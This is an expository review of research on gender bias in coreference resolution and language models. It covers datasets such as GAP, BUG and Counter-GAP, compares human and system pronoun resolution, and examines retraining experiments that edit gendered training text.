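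They then rescored 16 systems, using accuracy instead of F1, and most of the ratios barely changed. The larger SpanBERT system's ratio fell from 0.94 to 0.93. The extra names therefore don't explain why good systems do worse on feminine pronouns. Other differences between the passages could still matter. For example, Webster and colleagues noticed that many feminine pronouns in Wikipedia refer to characters in films and television.

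### Unequal accuracy without a stereotype

Even a perfectly balanced version of GAP would not measure stereotyping. The candidates are names of the same gender, and the dataset does not label whether a passage fits a stereotype. A system that treats every surgeon as a man could score 1, because GAP never requires a choice between a surgeon and a nurse. A system that does not associate jobs with gender could score 0.9 because it recognises fewer women's names.

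Unequal accuracy is itself a problem because a program that uses coreference to collect facts from Wikipedia would miss or misattribute more facts about women. But the size of the inequality depends on the text. On pronouns and names in OntoNotes, the 2017 system's ratio was only 0.75, while the rule-based system did better on feminine pronouns than on masculine ones, with a ratio of 1.12. These figures are less certain than those for GAP because the feminine pronouns in the OntoNotes test belong to only 104 groups of linked expressions.

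Later systems come closer to 1 on GAP. *Coreference Resolution as Query-based Span Prediction* (2019) reports a ratio of 0.97 for CorefQA, which treats coreference as question answering. *LingMess* (Otmazgin, Cattan and Goldberg, 2022) reports 0.96 for its system, with an F1 of 91.3 on masculine pronouns and 87.8 on feminine ones.

Part of this improvement comes from using a ratio, because the same difference in points gives a ratio closer to 1 when both scores are high. The relative gap between men and women is wider for the newer system when measured by how far each F1 score falls short of 100. On the test half of GAP, the 2017 system fell short by 32.3 points for men and 40.0 for women, so its shortfall was 24% larger for women. LingMess makes far fewer mistakes for both, falling short by 8.7 points for men and 12.2 for women, but its shortfall is 40% larger for women.

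### Searching for professions

To test stereotypes on natural text, Levy and colleagues needed sentences in which a pronoun refers to someone identified by occupation. They built a dataset called BUG in four steps:

1. They wrote 14 grammatical patterns, based on the sentences in Winogender and WinoBias. Each connects a noun to a pronoun that should refer to it. One of them matches phrases like "the officer who distinguished himself".
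2. They ran the patterns over Wikipedia, abstracts from the medical database PubMed, and research papers about Covid-19.
3. They kept only sentences with a noun from a list of 183 professions. This removed nouns that don't refer to people, as well as nouns like "princess" that already show gender.
4. They labelled each sentence as stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or neutral from US occupation figures for 2015, much as in WinoBias.

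The result is 108,419 sentences, many more than anyone could write by hand, and enough to train systems as well as test them.

| Source | Sentences | Masculine pronouns | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80,045 | 80% | 48,909 | 25,529 | 5,607 |
| PubMed | 24,307 | 66% | 4,099 | 3,665 | 16,543 |
| Covid-19 papers | 4,067 | 63% | 1,001 | 683 | 2,383 |
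| Total | 108,419 | 76% | 54,009 | 29,877 | 24,533 |

The table covers only sentences with one of 14 constructions and one of 183 professions, so it doesn't measure stereotypes in Wikipedia or medical research as a whole. The search misses a female engineer, for example, if the writer introduces her in one sentence and calls her "she" in the next. The totals also depend on the mix of sources. Relative to its size, Wikipedia produced six times as many matches as PubMed, and its sentences are much more often stereotypical. With more medical text, the same method would have produced a more balanced dataset.

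### When the pattern finds the wrong person

Levy and colleagues had 17 people check about 1,700 of the sentences, and these checkers judged 85% of the labels correct. The researchers also examined 30 errors. In 20, the grammar fit the pattern but the pronoun referred to someone else. One sentence mentions "a physician who respects her autonomy" and then a patient called Ann. "Her" refers to Ann, but BUG counts the physician as a woman. Seven more were ambiguous, including one in which the captain of the *Hiei* orders "her crew" to abandon ship, where "her" could refer to the captain or the ship.

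Such errors may not affect both genders equally. If a text contains few female captains, a larger share of the sentences that seem to mention one will actually use "her" for a ship or another person. A system that correctly links "her" to the ship would be marked wrong, and its answer would count as a failure on an anti-stereotypical sentence. Levy and colleagues report only the overall figure of 85%, which doesn't show how often this happens.

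### SpanBERT's results

Levy and colleagues tested coreference on Gold BUG, a human-checked subset of 1,720 sentences. SpanBERT linked the pronoun to the right person in 65.1% of them. It did 10.2 points better on masculine pronouns than on feminine ones, and its stereotype gap was 6.0 points. They also tested three machine translation models in eight languages and found both gaps in every case.

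The BUG paper compares SpanBERT's gap of 6.0 with a gap of 13.5 for an earlier system and suggests that SpanBERT may be less biased because it is larger. But the 13.5 comes from WinoBias, so the test sentences differ as well as the systems. WinoBias always offers a second occupation as a wrong answer, which BUG doesn't. The 13.5 also matches the 2017 system's gap on only the easier WinoBias sentences, which can be resolved by grammar alone. Testing whether SpanBERT is less biased would require running both systems on the same sentences.

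The 6.0 is also hard to interpret by itself, because BUG has more masculine pronouns and about twice as many sentences about typically male professions as about typically female ones. Suppose a system has no stereotypes about jobs but is right about 70% of masculine pronouns and only 60% of feminine ones. An invented test with 1,200 sentences has similar proportions to BUG:

| Pronoun | Profession | Label | Sentences | Correct |
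|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | Typically male | Stereotypical | 600 | 420 |
| Feminine | Typically female | Stereotypical | 100 | 60 |
| Masculine | Typically female | Anti-stereotypical | 300 | 210 |
| Feminine | Typically male | Anti-stereotypical | 200 | 120 |

The system gets 480 of the 700 stereotypical sentences right (68.6%) and 330 of the 500 anti-stereotypical ones (66.0%). It therefore has a stereotype gap of 2.6 points, even though it has no stereotypes about jobs. SpanBERT's accuracy differs between masculine and feminine pronouns by about as much as this system's, so a similar part of its 6.0-point stereotype gap could come from that difference. Levy and colleagues also released a subset of 25,844 sentences with equal numbers of men and women and of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Using this subset would reduce the problem, but they report SpanBERT's results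 for Gold BUG.

As the distance between the profession and the pronoun grows, SpanBERT's accuracy falls towards chance on both stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, and the gap between them shrinks. A small gap on long sentences may therefore just mean that the system resolves both kinds poorly. BUG doesn't have GAP's imbalance in distance, since the pronoun is on average 6.4 words from the profession in stereotypical sentences and 6.3 in anti-stereotypical ones.

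Language models also show a large difference between men and women on BUG. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DR.GAP*, tested six of them on both datasets before trying to reduce their bias. The differences in favour of masculine pronouns were:

| Model | GAP | BUG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.6 | 10.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.3 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.7 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.9 | 10.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.5 | 9.0 |
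| Llama 2 Alpaca 7B | 5.5 | 10.4 |

BUG's figures could be higher because its sentences mention professions, which can bring stereotypes into play. But the models differ greatly on GAP and hardly at all on BUG, where even SpanBERT had almost the same result. If bias in the models were the main cause, the figures for BUG should vary more. Some of the ten points may therefore come from the sentences, for example because the feminine ones are harder or more often mislabeled.

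### Editing natural text

Natural sentences have the vocabulary and length of real writing, but they don't come in minimal pairs, so a system's failure on a sentence about a female captain could come from something other than the pronoun. A compromise is to edit natural text.

In *The KNOWREF Coreference Corpus*, Emami, Trichelair and colleagues (2018) changed names in sentences where gender reveals who the pronoun refers to. In one, Warren apologises to Rose "but she refuses to accept". Changing Warren to Wanda removes the clue without changing who "she" refers to. Their dataset has 8,724 such sentences from Wikipedia, film subtitles and Reddit. It tests whether systems can resolve pronouns without gender clues, but not whether they treat "he" and "she" differently in the same sentence. Emami and colleagues see gender bias as one part of a wider failure to use context.

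Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-GAP*, restored the pairing. They searched 1,575 books of fiction for passages like those in GAP, but with two male and two female names in each. In one, Tom is jealous because Julia prefers Herbert, and Maria comments on it. The researchers made three more versions of each passage:

- In the control version, Tom and Herbert trade places, and so do Julia and Maria. Every role keeps its gender.
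- In the two swapped versions, the women take the men's roles and the men take the women's. All the pronouns and words like "lady" change to match.

The researchers chose fiction because swapping the genders of real people would produce false statements about history. Three workers labelled each version of a passage, and the researchers kept the passage only if the majority chose the same role in all four versions. After this and other checks, 1,002 of the 2,585 passages remained.

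The control version is important because changing the gender of a passage also changes its names, and systems can be sensitive to names for other reasons. Xie and colleagues therefore measured inconsistency, the share of pairs in which a system gets one version right and the other wrong. They calculated it for pairs that differ in gender and for pairs that don't, and subtracted:

$$\Delta I = I_{\text{across}} - I_{\text{within}}$$

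If a system is right on both masculine versions of a passage and wrong on both feminine ones, the result for that passage is 100% − 0% = 100%. If it makes a single mistake in the four versions, the result is 50% − 50% = 0, because one mistake could easily come from a name. They tested four versions of a coreference system, each built on a different pretrained model:

| Pretrained model | Inconsistent across genders | Inconsistent within a gender | Difference | Accuracy gap (male − female) |
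|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 20.76% | 15.97% | 4.79 | 3.59 |
| BERT, larger | 12.57% | 10.28% | 2.30 | 0.50 |
| SpanBERT, smaller | 13.62% | 11.08% | 2.54 | 2.30 |
| SpanBERT, larger | 7.53% | 6.04% | 1.50 | 1.85 |

All four differences in inconsistency are statistically significant, so gender does affect the answers. But most of the inconsistency also appears in the control version, where two people of the same gender trade places. For the larger SpanBERT, the share is about four fifths. Without the control, a researcher could have attributed all the inconsistency to gender. The larger BERT's accuracy gap is too small to be significant because passages where it favours men partly cancel out passages where it favours women.

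The same study has the clearest evidence of what happens without pairs. Xie and colleagues ran the larger SpanBERT on GAP, on their original passages alone, and on the full set with the edited versions:

| Test | Masculine | Feminine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 85.10% | 79.80% | +5.30 |
| Original fiction passages | 75.25% | 78.44% | −3.19 |
| Fiction with edited versions | 77.25% | 75.40% | +1.85 |

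The system seems to favour women on the original passages, but it slightly favours men when each passage appears with both genders. The feminine passages in these books must have been easier for reasons unrelated to the pronoun, whereas Kocijan and colleagues found the opposite in GAP. An unpaired test can therefore be wrong even about the direction of a bias.

Swapping the genders in a passage could make it sound unnatural, but the four systems were about equally accurate on the original and swapped passages. The choice of books is a bigger limitation, since around half of the passages come from old novels. Counter-GAP's candidates are names, so, like GAP, it doesn't measure stereotypes about jobs. A natural counterpart to WinoBias would need real sentences about people's occupations, each with a version in which only the gender changes.

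GAP, BUG and Counter-GAP also treat everyone as either "he" or "she". BUG's patterns wrongly match "his/her" as a reference to one gender. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) describes an alternative, GICoref, which consists of texts by and about transgender people, including some who are non-binary.

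## How people resolve the same pronouns

Crowdworkers wrote stereotypes about women into SNLI, but crowdworkers also resolved about 95% of the Winogender sentences as intended. So it isn't clear whether coreference systems are more stereotyped than the people who write and label their data. A fair comparison has to test both on the same sentences and score them the same way, and few studies do this.

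### Slower reading after an unexpected pronoun

Psychologists measured how occupational stereotypes affect reading well before anyone tested coreference systems for them. Kennison and Trofe (2003), in *Comprehending Pronouns*, collected ratings of how strongly people associate 405 nouns with men or women. They then chose 32 strongly male and 32 strongly female words for a reading experiment. A word such as "executive" or "secretary" was the subject of one sentence, and "he" or "she" was the subject of the next. When the pronoun went against the stereotype, people read the two stretches of text just after it more slowly.

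Reali, Esaulova and colleagues (2015), in *Role descriptions induce gender mismatch effects in eye movements during reading*, found a similar delay without using job titles. One of their texts describes someone who installs power lines and checks voltage, then refers to that person as "he" or "she". An unexpected pronoun affected both early and late measures of eye movement for strongly stereotyped jobs, such as blacksmith or beautician, but only early measures for moderately stereotyped ones, such as lawyer. Readers therefore seem to recover quickly from a mismatch with a weaker stereotype. Reali and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people judged whether two words, such as "surgeon" and "sister", could apply to the same person. People found it hard to suppress the stereotype even when the instructions encouraged them to reconsider it.

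Readers who are delayed by a pronoun can still resolve it correctly, however. *Brain potentials reflect violations of gender stereotypes* (Osterhout, Bersick and McLaughlin, 1997) reports a distinctive brain response to sentences that violated a stereotype, even when the readers judged those sentences acceptable. The effect also depends on context. *Performance-related feedback as a strategy to overcome spontaneous occupational stereotypes* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers had no difficulty with "herself" after an earlier sentence had called the electrician "a cautious woman". Such reactions also don't necessarily reveal what people believe. *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (2025) cites an experiment in which listeners used gender stereotypes to anticipate who was performing an action, regardless of their own attitudes to gender.

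### Questions about a sentence that has disappeared

Lior and Stanovsky (2023), in *Comparing Humans and Models on a Similar Scale*, tested people and coreference systems on the same sentences. According to the dual-process theory they started from, people use shortcuts such as stereotypes in fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and can correct the resulting mistakes through slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) if they have enough time and attention. People in a hurry should therefore make more stereotyped mistakes.

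The researchers recruited 33 workers on Mechanical Turk for two experiments. In the first, a worker saw a sentence such as "The developer talked to the cashier and invited him for a cup of coffee". The sentence then disappeared, and the worker had to say whether the cashier's gender was male, female, neutral or unknown. A coreference system gives the equivalent of "male" by linking "him" to the cashier. Half the questions were about something else, such as who was talking, so that workers wouldn't look only for pronouns. After every answer, workers learned whether they were right.

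Each worker had a personal time limit for seeing the sentence:

$$t=\alpha\, r\, l$$

Here $r$ is the worker's usual pace in seconds per word, $l$ is the number of words, and $\alpha$ is 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. With a pace of 0.6 seconds per word and $\alpha=0.5$, a 15-word sentence stays on the screen for 4.5 seconds. The researchers measured the pace by timing workers as they read a sentence and answered a question about it. Because the pace includes answering time, the longest limit ($\alpha=0.75$) may not have rushed anyone much.

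The next table gives the percentage of correct answers. The synthetic sentences come from WinoBias and Winogender, and the natural ones from the human-checked part of BUG. SpanBERT (2020) and s2e (2021) are coreference systems.

| | Natural, pro- | Natural, anti- | Gap | Synthetic, pro- | Synthetic, anti- | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, α = 0.75 | 87.8 | 82.8 | 5.0 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 0.1 |
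| People, α = 0.5 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 6.5 | 88.8 | 87.6 | 1.2 |
| People, α = 0.25 | 82.6 | 75.7 | 6.9 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 0.2 |
| SpanBERT | 62.2 | 60.0 | 2.2 | 86.5 | 73.4 | 13.1 |
| s2e | 61.7 | 59.3 | 2.4 | 91.3 | 77.7 | 13.6 |

Lior and Stanovsky summarise this by saying that people made about 3% more biased decisions than the systems on natural sentences, and that the systems made about 12% more than people on synthetic ones. These are differences in percentage points, and they match the results at the time limits where people and systems were closest. Time pressure had less effect than expected from the theory. On natural sentences, people's gap grew by 1.9 points from the longest limit to the shortest. On synthetic sentences, the gap stayed near zero, even though people's accuracy was about ten points lower at the shortest limit.

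In the second experiment, workers went through each sentence one word at a time, choosing between the real next word and a wrong one, and the researchers timed their choice of the pronoun. They then ranked the times for pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences from fastest to slowest and compared times of equal rank. Anti-stereotypical pronouns took longer only in the slower half of responses for natural sentences, and only in the slowest fifth for synthetic ones. If stereotypes mainly affected people's quickest reactions, the delay should have appeared among the fast responses too.

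Coreference systems have no reading time, so the researchers used the time people needed to match each system's accuracy. If a system resolved 80% of the pro-stereotypical sentences, it was assigned the time by which people had completed 80% of theirs. By this measure, too, the systems were less biased on natural sentences than on synthetic ones, while people were more biased on the natural ones. The measure is only an analogy, because a system's mistakes don't come from running out of time.

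### What explains the reversal

Lior and Stanovsky suggest that people mastered the synthetic sentences, which follow a few templates, and so didn't need stereotypes to do well. This is plausible, since the workers gave about 3,000 answers on these sentences, at least 90 each on average, and got feedback every time. Comparing each worker's early and late answers would test the explanation, but the paper doesn't report this. For the systems, the researchers point to low accuracy on natural sentences. Stereotypes do little to improve the accuracy of a system that gets about 40% of both kinds wrong.

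Most of the reversal comes from the systems. Their average gap falls by 11 points from synthetic to natural sentences, while the average gap for people rises by less than 6.

There is only weak evidence that people are more biased than systems on natural sentences. The systems' scores come from just 431 pro-stereotypical and 271 anti-stereotypical sentences. The standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is therefore almost 4 points, which is more than the difference between people and systems. The gap also depends on which sentences are used. SpanBERT's gap was 6.0 points on all 1,720 of BUG's checked sentences, about the same as people's gap here, but 2.2 points on the selection that Lior and Stanovsky balanced across professions. The 12-point difference on synthetic sentences, however, is much too large to be chance.

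The scoring could hide some human stereotyping, though. If the sentence used "him" for the cashier and a worker answered "female", the researchers ignored the answer, because it doesn't show that the worker linked the pronoun to the wrong person. But a worker who had forgotten the pronoun and guessed from the stereotype would give the same answer. If the sentence had used "her", that guess would have counted as correct. On synthetic sentences, answers ignored for such reasons made up about 2% of the total at the longer limits and 5% at the shortest. In the extreme case that all of the 5% were stereotyped guesses about anti-stereotypical sentences, counting them as mistakes would raise people's gap from 0.2 to about 8 points, still well below the systems' 13.

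The systems tended to make mistakes on professions that are heavily male or female, while people made mistakes on a wider range, including more balanced ones. Lior and Stanovsky conclude that the systems' biases resemble the decisions of people with limited attention. The overall scores partly support this conclusion, but the difference in mistakes is evidence against it.

*Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) compared people with two language models from 2024 on short sentences that mostly don't mention occupations, such as "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question." The names and pronouns in each sentence were all male or all female.

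| | Male sentences | Female sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52.9% | 49.1% | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 34.9% | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.9% | 29.3% | 18.6 |

The scores are low because only confident answers counted as correct. "Probably Matthew" counted as wrong even if Matthew was the right person. The models may therefore have been less sure about women rather than wrong more often. Either way, they treated male and female sentences much less equally than people did, even though the sentences contained few occupational stereotypes to rely on.

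### Removing gender clues from the text

Annotators' stereotypes could also affect the labels that systems learn from. Cao and Daumé (2020), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, tested which gender clues annotators use. They distinguish four kinds of gender:

- Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes for agreement. The Italian word for "victim", for example, is feminine even if the victim is a man. Most linguists think English has no grammatical gender.
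- Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "mother" or "Mrs."
- Referential gender is the gender that a text gives a particular person, for example by using "she".
- Social gender consists of the roles and expectations that a society attaches to gender, such as the expectation that a nurse will be a woman.

In "My cousin is a librarian", no word has lexical gender, so a reader who imagines a woman is relying on social gender. Different kinds of gender can also conflict, as with some men who perform in drag and are called "she" on stage and "he" the rest of the time.

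For their experiment, Cao and Daumé collected Wikipedia passages with a pronoun and two names, similar to those in GAP, except that the names could differ in gender. They then removed the gender clues separately and in combination. They replaced "she" with "they", "xey" or "ze" and "sister" with "sibling", deleted titles like "Mrs.", and changed each name to an initial and a random surname. One passage about Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt, the younger sister of Lyndon B. Johnson, became one about M. Booth, the younger sibling of T. Schneider.

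Crowdworkers were significantly less accurate when the pronouns were gender-neutral, and they were also less accurate without names. Removing gendered nouns like "sister" or titles like "Mrs." had no significant effect, perhaps because only 49% of the passages contained such nouns and 3% contained titles. Five coreference systems showed mostly the same pattern but were less accurate than people throughout.

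Cao and Daumé conclude that annotators rely most on gender, and especially on social stereotypes. Their experiment supports the claim about gender better than the claim about stereotypes. A reader who decides that "she" is Rebekah and not Lyndon is using knowledge about names, which is usually right and has little to do with stereotypes about roles. To isolate stereotypes, the researchers compared passages without any gender clues with passages in which they restored only the pronouns. But restoring every pronoun also lets readers compare the pronouns with each other. In their example, Liang "saw herself in the mirror", so a later "he" is probably someone else, whatever the reader believes about men and women. Unfamiliar pronouns such as "xey" may also have made the neutral passages harder to read.

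### Texts by and about transgender people

Cao and Daumé also created GICoref, a set of 95 documents that includes Wikipedia articles about non-binary people, articles from LGBTQ periodicals, and fan fiction. Its pronouns are 35% "they", 27% "he", 20% "she", and 18% neopronouns, which are newer alternatives such as "ze". Some people in these texts change their name or pronouns partway through. The researchers marked where a text uses the wrong pronoun for a transgender person or a name the person no longer uses.

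Cao and Daumé annotated the GICoref texts separately, and their annotations agreed with an F1 score of 92, so careful readers can resolve these texts consistently. The five systems scored between 32.5 and 34.3 by the same measure. Stanford's neural system scored 34.2, compared with about 60 on the usual OntoNotes test.

Pronouns may explain only part of that drop, since the texts also differ in other ways. *Transforming Dutch* (2024) describes a Danish study in which researchers replaced the gendered pronouns in an ordinary corpus with neutral ones, and the system's overall score fell only slightly. But a system can make many mistakes with pronouns without its overall score falling much. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) cites a more direct comparison by Baumler and Rudinger, who tested systems on sentences modelled on puzzles like Winogender. The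 systems did consistently worse on singular "they" than on plural "they".

Cao and Daumé also checked how often the systems recognised a pronoun as referring to anyone at all. All five found at least 95% of the uses of "he" and "she". On average, they found about 90% of the uses of "they" but only 13% of neopronouns, and two of the Stanford systems never recognised a neopronoun. A system that doesn't treat "ze" as a pronoun can't link it to anyone, so these failures can occur without any stereotype about what men and women do.

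### Human baselines in four languages

*Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison with people to Korean, Japanese and Chinese as well as English, but tested personality ratings instead of pronouns. Each of six language models played a hiring manager who had just decided to hire "Candidate A". The candidate's sex was the only personal detail in the prompt. The model then rated the candidate on the 100 statements of the HEXACO personality questionnaire. Repeating this 400 times for each model, language and sex produced 1.92 million ratings.

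They concentrated on emotionality, which covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. Their measure, Cohen's $d$, divides the difference between the average ratings of women and men by the average spread of the ratings:

$$d=\frac{M_{\text{female}}-M_{\text{male}}}{(SD_{\text{female}}+SD_{\text{male}})/2}$$

A positive value means higher emotionality for women. The human baselines come from an earlier study of 48 countries.

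| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 (US) | 0.41 (South Korea) | 0.47 (Japan) | 0.65 (Hong Kong) |
| Claude | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The models' values range from 0.06 to 2.04, about two and a half times as wide as the range for all 48 countries (0.41 to 1.19). The three American models exceeded the local human baseline in every language, except for Gemini in English. Claude's value in Korean was five times the baseline. The three East Asian models were mostly below the baseline.

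The human figures, however, come from an earlier study in which people rated their own personalities. The Korean 0.41 is therefore the difference between how Korean women and men describe themselves, and it doesn't show how strongly Koreans stereotype a stranger. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and compare only the sizes of the two differences.

The spread in people's ratings also reflects differences between individuals, while the spread in a model's ratings reflects how much its answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. If the average ratings of women and men differ by 0.2 points, a spread of 0.5 gives a $d$ of 0.4, and a spread of 0.1 gives a $d$ of 2. A model could therefore get a high $d$ from a small difference in averages just by answering very consistently. Choi and colleagues report the same general pattern with other effect-size formulas. For a closer comparison, people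 in each country could rate Candidate A from the same prompt.

A close match can be misleading. Syn-Pro, a model built for the Japanese market, came close to the Japanese baseline (0.54 compared with 0.47), but it exaggerated the difference in sentimentality (0.63 compared with 0.39) and slightly reversed the difference in anxiety (−0.04 compared with 0.14).

### Human performance as a standard

Human answers help check whether a test is fair, as they did for Winogender. With unlimited time, Lior and Stanovsky's workers answered 94.5% of the gender questions correctly, so the sentences in those questions pass this check too.

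Human performance is hard to define as a target because it depends so much on who takes part. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 people and more than 40 configurations of language models to classify uses of "they" on Reddit. The word could refer to several people, to one specific person, or to nobody in particular, as in "any expert worth their salt". Crowdworkers were right about 69% of the time and local students 81%. The majority vote of the students and the crowdworkers who reported expertise in English was right 86.2% of the time. The best person scored 95.7%, and the best model, Kimi K3, scored 94.5%.

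That model was significantly less accurate when "they" meant one specific person than when it was plural, while people did about equally well on both. Its high overall score doesn't reflect this weakness, which matters for people who use "they" as their pronoun. The instructions classed "everyone" as plural, but many participants followed the general definition instead. These mistakes led Hartmann to revise the categories. All the participants were women aged 20 to 27, whom Hartmann chose as the people most likely to do well, so another group might have scored lower.

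Instructions can also change the human baseline. In *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, three people had about the same bias towards male pronouns as GPT-4. Their bias fell by about 20% when they were allowed to look up unfamiliar occupations online, for example in labour statistics. Three people are too few to establish a baseline.

Bias also raises a problem that accuracy doesn't, because people disapprove of some of their own reactions. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which participants read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery. When asked who was more likely to be a doctor, 93% said both were equally likely. They also gave low ratings for fairness and intelligence to someone who considered the man more likely. Yet the reading experiments show that people hesitate when a pronoun goes against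 a stereotype. A developer who copied people's quick reactions would build in a bias that most people reject when they think about it.

For stereotype gaps, it makes more sense to treat human performance as a minimum. A system that does worse than hurried crowdworkers has a clear problem, but one that matches them may still not be good enough, because it can apply the same preference to millions of documents, whereas different readers make different mistakes. For neopronouns, crowdworkers may not provide a suitable minimum, since many may never have seen "xey" or "ze". Cao and Daumé doubt that crowdworkers' judgments should serve as the "gold standard", and suggest hiring or consulting people with relevant personal experience.

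## Experiments that change the training data

Editing one source of training text and retraining the system can show whether that source gave the system its bias. Word counts and test sentences can't show this, because different sources have similar gender skews. Some researchers have edited a whole coreference corpus, while others have changed less than 1% of the words in a short stretch of pretraining.

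### What an edit can establish

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition of cause for experiments that change the training data. A property of the training text causes a behaviour if a controlled change to the property measurably changes the behaviour. The property doesn't have to be the only cause, and changing it doesn't have to make the behaviour disappear.

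Their experiment on factual knowledge shows how much of a behaviour can remain after related documents are removed from the training data. They reran the part of training in which a language model first learned certain facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but replaced the documents that mention both halves of a fact (here, Paris and France) with unrelated ones. The retrained model got fewer of these facts right, but its accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always giving the most common answer. The removed documents had helped the model learn the facts, but it could also learn them from other text.

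### Gender swapping in OntoNotes

Zhao and colleagues retrained the neural and statistical systems, two of the three they had tested on WinoBias. They first used a program that finds names automatically to replace the names in OntoNotes with codes. "Barack Obama" became "E1 E2", and a later "Obama" in the same document became "E2", so the text still linked the two names. Without this step, swapping the gendered words would turn "John went to his house" into "John went to her house", which suggests that the house belongs to someone else.

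Mechanical Turk workers marked gendered phrases in part of OntoNotes and rewrote them for the other gender. The researchers compared the two versions and extracted rules, such as changing "she" to "he" and "mother" to "father". If workers had rewritten a word in several ways, the researchers kept the most common one. "Her" becomes "him" in "I saw her" but "his" in "her house", so its rule depends on the part of speech. The systems then trained on both the original text and the gender-swapped copy.

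Adding a gender-swapped copy of the training text evens out how often each word appears with "he" and "she". If "engineer" goes with "he" 90 times and with "she" 10 times, the swapped copy has 10 and 90, and the combined text has 100 of each. This removes both the imbalance between men and women and the association between gender and jobs, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

The other two changes concern resources from outside OntoNotes. The neural system uses word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from large amounts of text so that words with similar uses are close together. In these vectors, "programmer" tends to be closer to "man" than to "woman". Zhao and colleagues replaced the vectors with a version designed to remove such associations. The statistical system instead uses Bergsma and Lin's list of nouns, and the researchers made its male and female counts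 equal for every noun.

These are the neural system's results on the Type 1 sentences, in which grammar alone can't determine what the pronoun refers to. The first column of scores is for ordinary OntoNotes text.

| Training data | OntoNotes | Pro-stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.7 | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 |
| Names replaced | 66.4 | 73.5 | 51.2 | 21.3 |
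| Names replaced, debiased vectors | 66.5 | 67.2 | 59.3 | 7.9 |
| Names replaced, swapped copy added | 66.2 | 65.1 | 59.2 | 5.9 |
| All three changes | 66.3 | 63.9 | 62.8 | 1.1 |

The paper reports a gap of 21.3 for the version with only the names replaced, although the two scores differ by 22.3. The gap of 5.9 comes from a system that uses the swapped copy but the ordinary vectors, so the rows don't form a single series of steps.

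The table shows that the two sources of bias reinforce each other. Compared with making all three changes, the gap is about 7 points larger when only OntoNotes is still skewed and about 5 points larger when only the vectors are. When both are still skewed, the gap is about 20 points larger, well above the 12 points from adding the separate effects. Much of the bias therefore depends on the combination, so OntoNotes's share can't be given as a single percentage.

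After the changes, the system's score on anti-stereotypical sentences rose by 13.4 points and its score on pro-stereotypical ones fell by 12.1, so the average barely changed. The system had lost a clue that gave the right answer on pro-stereotypical sentences and the wrong answer on anti-stereotypical ones, but it hadn't become better at understanding the sentences. Its score on OntoNotes fell by 1.4 points, nearly all of it from replacing the names, which are useful for coreference. On the half of WinoBias kept for the final test, the Type 1 gap fell from 27.2 to 2.1.

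With the names replaced, the statistical system's Type 1 gap was 9.1. Adding the swapped copy of OntoNotes reduced the gap only to 7.7, a drop of less than 2 points, compared with about 15 for the system discussed above. Balancing the noun list reduced it to 0.2. Zhao and colleagues left out the rule-based system because it can't be retrained. But it also looks up gender in Bergsma and Lin's list, so running it with a balanced list would have been a simple and informative test.

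*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) calls adding swapped copies "counterfactual data augmentation". The method leaves a gendered word unchanged if it refers to a named person, because swapping would produce phrases like "King Elizabeth". This keeps the text accurate, but passages about named people keep their original skew. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) applies a simple swap of gendered words to a later neural system and reports no significant loss of overall performance.

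### Changing pronouns late in pretraining

Retraining a large language model from the start for every edit to its training data is usually too expensive. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of 16 language models, all trained on public text in a known order, with many copies of each model saved during training. The researchers can therefore return to a saved copy and repeat only the rest of the training, with the same text in the same order except for the edit. They keep the order fixed because earlier research suggested that it can affect bias too.

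"Pythia: A Suite for Analyzing Large Language Models Across Training and Scaling" reports an experiment that repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training, or 7% of the total, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The experiment used four models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. A longer run of the 1.4-billion-parameter model covered the last 63 billion tokens, or 21%. Unlike gender swapping, this edit left the feminine pronouns as they were, so the final part of the training had a large surplus of them.

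To test the models, the researchers rewrote the pro-stereotypical half of WinoBias without its pronouns. In one item, a mover greets a librarian and asks the librarian where the books are. The model must choose whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". The score is the share of items for which it chooses the stereotypical pronoun, so 0.5 means no bias. Editing the training data lowered the score at every model size, and the largest model went from favouring stereotypical pronouns to favouring anti-stereotypical ones.

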